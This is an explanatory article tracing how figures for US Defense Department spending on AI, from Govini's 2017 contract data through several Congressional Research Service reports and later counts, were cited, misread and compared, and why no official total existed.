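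Newsweek covered the story the same day in *U.S. Is Losing to Russia and China in War for Artificial Intelligence* (O'Connor, 2017). The headline goes well beyond Govini's data, which include no Russian or Chinese spending. Work's foreword says the two countries are rapidly reaching parity with the United States, but he is referring to guided weapons and battle networks, the technology of the Second Offset. On AI, he warns only that US forces could fall behind, and O'Connor's article says the same below the headline.

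The dollar figures reached a wide audience on December 3, when Davenport reported in the Washington Post that spending had risen to $7.4 billion from $5.6 billion five years earlier. He named all three fields, as did Nextgov and C4ISRNET, so their readers could see that the total was not for AI alone. The Post and Nextgov described the growth less accurately. Davenport wrote that DoD had "steadily increased" its spending, but in Govini's yearly figures, spending on several technologies did not rise steadily. Nextgov reported a jump in all three fields, though big data spending rose by only about 3.5 percent in five years.

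Davenport also set the spending in the context of an arms race with China, but nobody outside China had a comparable figure for judging whether $7.4 billion was enough. More than a year later, Congress's researchers noted that no credible public information existed on how much China spent on military AI.

### The $600 million figure

Those researchers work for the Congressional Research Service (CRS), and they kept Govini's count in use the longest. *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* came out in April 2018 as a CRS introduction to military AI for members of Congress. Daniel Hoadley, a US Air Force fellow at CRS, wrote the first version, and Kelley Sayler, a CRS analyst, updated it later. Each of the four versions below includes a figure from Govini.

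| Version | DoD's unclassified AI spending | Sources cited |
|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | Just over $600 million in FY2016 | Govini, page 9 |
| January 2019 | Just over $600 million in FY2016, over $800 million in FY2017 | Govini, page 9 |
| November 2019 | Just over $600 million in FY2016, $927 million in FY2020 | Govini, page 9; DoD's overview of its FY2020 budget request |
| November 2020 | Just over $600 million in FY2016, $2.5 billion in FY2021 including autonomy | Govini, page 9; DoD's overview of its FY2021 budget request |

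The $600 million is probably not Govini's total for DoD spending on AI. Page 9 of the Govini report covers only Learning & Intelligence, one of the three segments in the AI category. Hoadley also took a chart from that page and titled it "DOD Spending on AI: FY2012-FY2017", without mentioning in the text or the title that the numbers are for one segment.

CRS did not explain its choice, so the mix-up is an inference, but the numbers strongly support it. In January 2019 Sayler added a figure of "over $800 million" for FY2017, which fits the $863 million that Govini gives for Learning & Intelligence. The whole AI category came to $2.44 billion that year. For $600 million to have been the AI total in FY2016, spending would have had to halve from about $1.24 billion in FY2012 and then quadruple in one year.

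The same version of the CRS report also contains the larger number. In a note to the section on Russia, Sayler compares the estimated value of Russia's entire AI industry with DoD's spending on AI in 2017, which she puts at $2.4 billion, citing page 7 of Govini's report. That page covers all three categories and gives AI's share of the total as 33 percent. The CRS report therefore gives two figures for DoD's AI spending in 2017, one about three times the other, and does not explain the difference. Both the note and the $600 million figure remained in CRS's version of November 2019.

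Hoadley may have chosen the Learning & Intelligence segment because he considered it the part of Govini's count closest to AI proper. That would have been a reasonable motive, since the full category includes virtual reality and supercomputers. But the segment is an odd choice, because its largest part is modeling and simulation, which often involves no AI, and it leaves out computer vision. Project Maven, which CRS calls the spearhead of the military's effort to bring AI into combat, was mainly a computer vision program.

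The mistake made the military's effort look smaller relative to the private sector's. Shortly before giving the $600 million figure, Hoadley cites an estimate that US technology companies invested $20 billion to $30 billion in AI in 2016. That is 33 to 50 times DoD's supposed total, but only 8 to 12 times Govini's full AI category for FY2017. The private sector was far ahead either way, but the CRS report made the gap look about four times as wide.

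If the inference is right, the CRS figure supplies the FY2016 total for Learning & Intelligence, which Govini's report does not give in its text. The segment grew by 13.7 percent a year between FY2012 and FY2017. At a constant rate, it would have reached about $759 million in FY2016, but the CRS figure is some $150 million lower. Well over half of the segment's five-year increase would therefore have come in FY2017, the year that Govini had to estimate. Advanced Computing follows the same pattern, which makes the growth of AI spending as a whole look less steady.

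### Joining contracts to budgets

In January 2019 Sayler had at least compared two years from the same source. She had also replaced "investment in AI" with "expenditures in AI contracts", which more accurately described what Govini counted. The November 2019 version called the money investments again and dropped the FY2017 figure. The Congressional Research Service instead reported that DoD's unclassified investments had grown from just over $600 million in FY2016 to $927 million in FY2020.

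The two figures measure different things. The $600 million is money that DoD had committed under contracts with outside suppliers, as classified by a private company. The $927 million is what DoD requested for FY2020, under its own definition of AI, in a budget overview published in March 2019. A budget also covers in-house research, which a count of contracts leaves out.

The choice of starting figure matters just as much. An increase from $600 million to $927 million is a rise of about 50 percent in four years. If Sayler had kept the FY2017 figure from her previous version, the rise would have been about 7 percent in three years. Measured from Govini's full AI category, spending would seem to have fallen by more than 60 percent. None of these comparisons reliably measures growth, because DoD and Govini counted different things as AI.

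A year later the Congressional Research Service updated the end figure to $2.5 billion in FY2021, "including investments in autonomy", which made the rise more than fourfold. CRS discloses this change of scope only for the end figure, and Govini's Learning & Intelligence segment has no category for autonomous systems. CRS does not say how much of the $2.5 billion was for autonomy, so readers can't tell from the increase of almost $1.6 billion over the previous year's request how much faster DoD was investing in AI, or whether it was investing faster at all.

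The commercial figures beside DoD's number also changed. The first two versions give the $20 billion to $30 billion that technology companies invested in 2016. In November 2019 Sayler switched to venture capital investment, which she put at $8 billion for 2018, and in November 2020 she gave $18.5 billion for 2019. The drop between the first two figures comes only from the change in definition, so someone comparing the versions could wrongly conclude that private investment in AI had collapsed and then recovered.

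### Why Congress had no official total

The Congressional Research Service relied on a private company for a number about the defense budget because the budget had no line for AI. DoD requests and tracks its research money under headings called program elements, and none of them was for AI. Hoadley wrote in the service's 2018 version that the level of AI appropriations was therefore not easy to determine. In the defense authorization act for FY2018, for example, the Army's AI money was spread across program elements for computer and software technology, advanced computer science and ground robotics. Other AI money was inside the budgets of larger systems.

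Govini searched contracts, so it could find AI work regardless of which budget line had paid for it. It also offered six years of figures in a form that anyone could copy. But contract data show where money went after Congress had approved it, so a member of Congress can't use them to find out how much AI money is in the bill under debate.

Hoadley suggested that Congress might create a separate program element for AI. In the January 2019 version, the Congressional Research Service (CRS) added the counterargument that a dedicated budget line could lead to "a false precision". If the Navy spent $100 million developing a new sonar, for example, and part of its software used machine learning to tell submarines from whales, an official would have to decide whether to list the software, the whole sonar or nothing under AI. The total would look exact whatever the choice. CRS quotes an expert, Steve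 Mills, who made a similar point about buying the technology: "We will not buy AI. It will be used to solve problems".

The usefulness of program elements would have depended on how well AI was defined. Congress had ordered the Secretary of Defense to produce a definition by August 2019, but according to the Congressional Research Service (CRS), there was still no official one in November 2020. DoD's inspector general had found in 2020 that each military service used a different definition, and that people within the same service sometimes did too. This affected which projects the services reported to the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), the office that DoD had set up in 2018 to coordinate its AI work. It also makes the count of "over 600 active AI projects" in the last two versions of the CRS report less reliable than it looks. The inspector general recommended a process to account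 for AI projects accurately.

DoD's 2018 AI strategy describes AI as the ability of machines to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence, as GAO notes in *Artificial Intelligence* (2022). That definition suits a strategy but doesn't help much in sorting contracts, because a great deal of ordinary software does work that people used to do. The research organization CNA (2020) also found a lack of consensus between academic researchers and DoD on what AI is. In March 2022 GAO was still urging DoD to improve how it inventories its AI work.

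### The debate over funding

Hoadley used Govini's chart in discussing the debate over whether DoD should spend more. Lieutenant General John Shanahan, who led Project Maven and later the JAIC, was among those who thought it should, and named funding as a barrier to progress. The Army Science Board, which advises the Army, concluded in 2017 that the service lacked the money to pursue disruptive technology such as AI. Ed Felten told a Senate subcommittee in December 2017 that federal funding for AI research had been "relatively flat" while the field grew much more important.

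Felten's description and Govini's growth rate of 14.5 percent a year could both be accurate, although they seem to conflict. Felten was speaking about research across the federal government, while Govini counted contracts of every kind in one department. Much of the growth Govini found came from technologies such as virtual reality, which DoD was buying for training as well as studying. The chart CRS printed did not separate research from purchases, so readers could not use it to tell whether the two accounts conflict.

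The case against large spending increases was that companies were already paying for most of the research. The White House's 2017 National Security Strategy called for partnerships to direct private research toward national security. Its budget office's guidance for FY2019 told departments to look for research programs that the private sector could do more efficiently, and to consider changing or ending those that no longer needed federal money. Matthijs Broer, the CIA's chief technology officer, argued that when companies take a product 90 percent of the way to military use, it would be irresponsible to spend taxpayers' money on the same work.

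Much depends on that last 10 percent. CRS notes that many commercial applications need significant modification before the military can use them. A program that recognizes cats in online videos has learned from clear, close-range pictures, whereas drone footage is neither clear nor close-range. Paul Scharre, a defense analyst, told a House subcommittee that there were many barriers to bringing commercial AI into DoD, and CRS says Congress might have to reform the purchasing rules. If Scharre was right, neither more money alone nor telling DoD to buy commercially would achieve much.

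Few leading commercial AI companies appear on Govini's list of contractors. This fits Scharre's view, but it could also mean that DoD had too little money for them.

By January 2019, the Congressional Research Service was reporting that funding had risen. The JAIC had a budget of $1.75 billion over six years, or about $290 million a year, and DARPA had announced a $2 billion investment over several years in more than 20 AI programs. Some experts still thought DoD would need more money to keep pace with its competitors. CRS presented both sides in much the same terms until 2020, without choosing between them.

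### Later counts

Later figures for AI spending differ in what they include, so they are not simply updates of Govini's. The table compares the most prominent ones.

| Figure | Period | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| $863 million (Govini) | FY2017 | DoD contracts in Learning & Intelligence, the likely source of CRS's "over $800 million" |
| $2.44 billion (Govini) | FY2017 | DoD contracts in the whole AI category, including virtual reality and supercomputing |
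| $927 million (Congressional Research Service) | FY2020 | DoD's budget request for AI |
| $2.5 billion (Congressional Research Service) | FY2021 | DoD's budget request for AI and autonomy |
| $3.19 billion (Govini for Stanford HAI) | FY2022 | AI contracts and grants across the whole federal government, as revised in 2024 |

The $2.44 billion and $2.5 billion figures are almost equal, but they count largely different things, so they don't show that DoD's effort stood still for four years. Govini included virtual training grounds and had no category for autonomous vehicles, while DoD's figure covers autonomy. Govini's FY2022 figure is also not directly comparable with its 2017 count, because it includes civilian agencies and grants, and Govini had changed its categories by then.

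These figures are all far above CSET's yearly average because its $536 million covers the entire federal government since 2005 but includes only contracts that explicitly mention AI or machine learning.

Large contracts add to the confusion. The Congressional Research Service reports that in May 2020 the JAIC awarded Booz Allen Hamilton an $800 million contract to bring AI to the battlefield. That award is nearly as large as the whole Learning & Intelligence segment in FY2017. A list of awards could include the full $800 million, while a count of obligations would include only what DoD committed each year, which could be a small fraction of that.

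A tally by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), a magazine on global security, counts money by company instead of by technology. In July 2026, the magazine reported that more than $5.8 billion in total had been earmarked for nine notable AI firms. It chose firms that had recently received awards from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, or that owned a sizable stake in a company that had. The tally helps show who benefits from military AI, but it does not measure DoD's AI budget, because it leaves out every other supplier and may include money for things other than AI.

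The Bulletin also reports that the Pentagon has prioritized "other transaction" agreements, which one expert told the magazine are well suited to sweetheart deals. Ordinary contract records leave these agreements out, so repeating Govini's count today from those records alone could miss a growing part of the spending.
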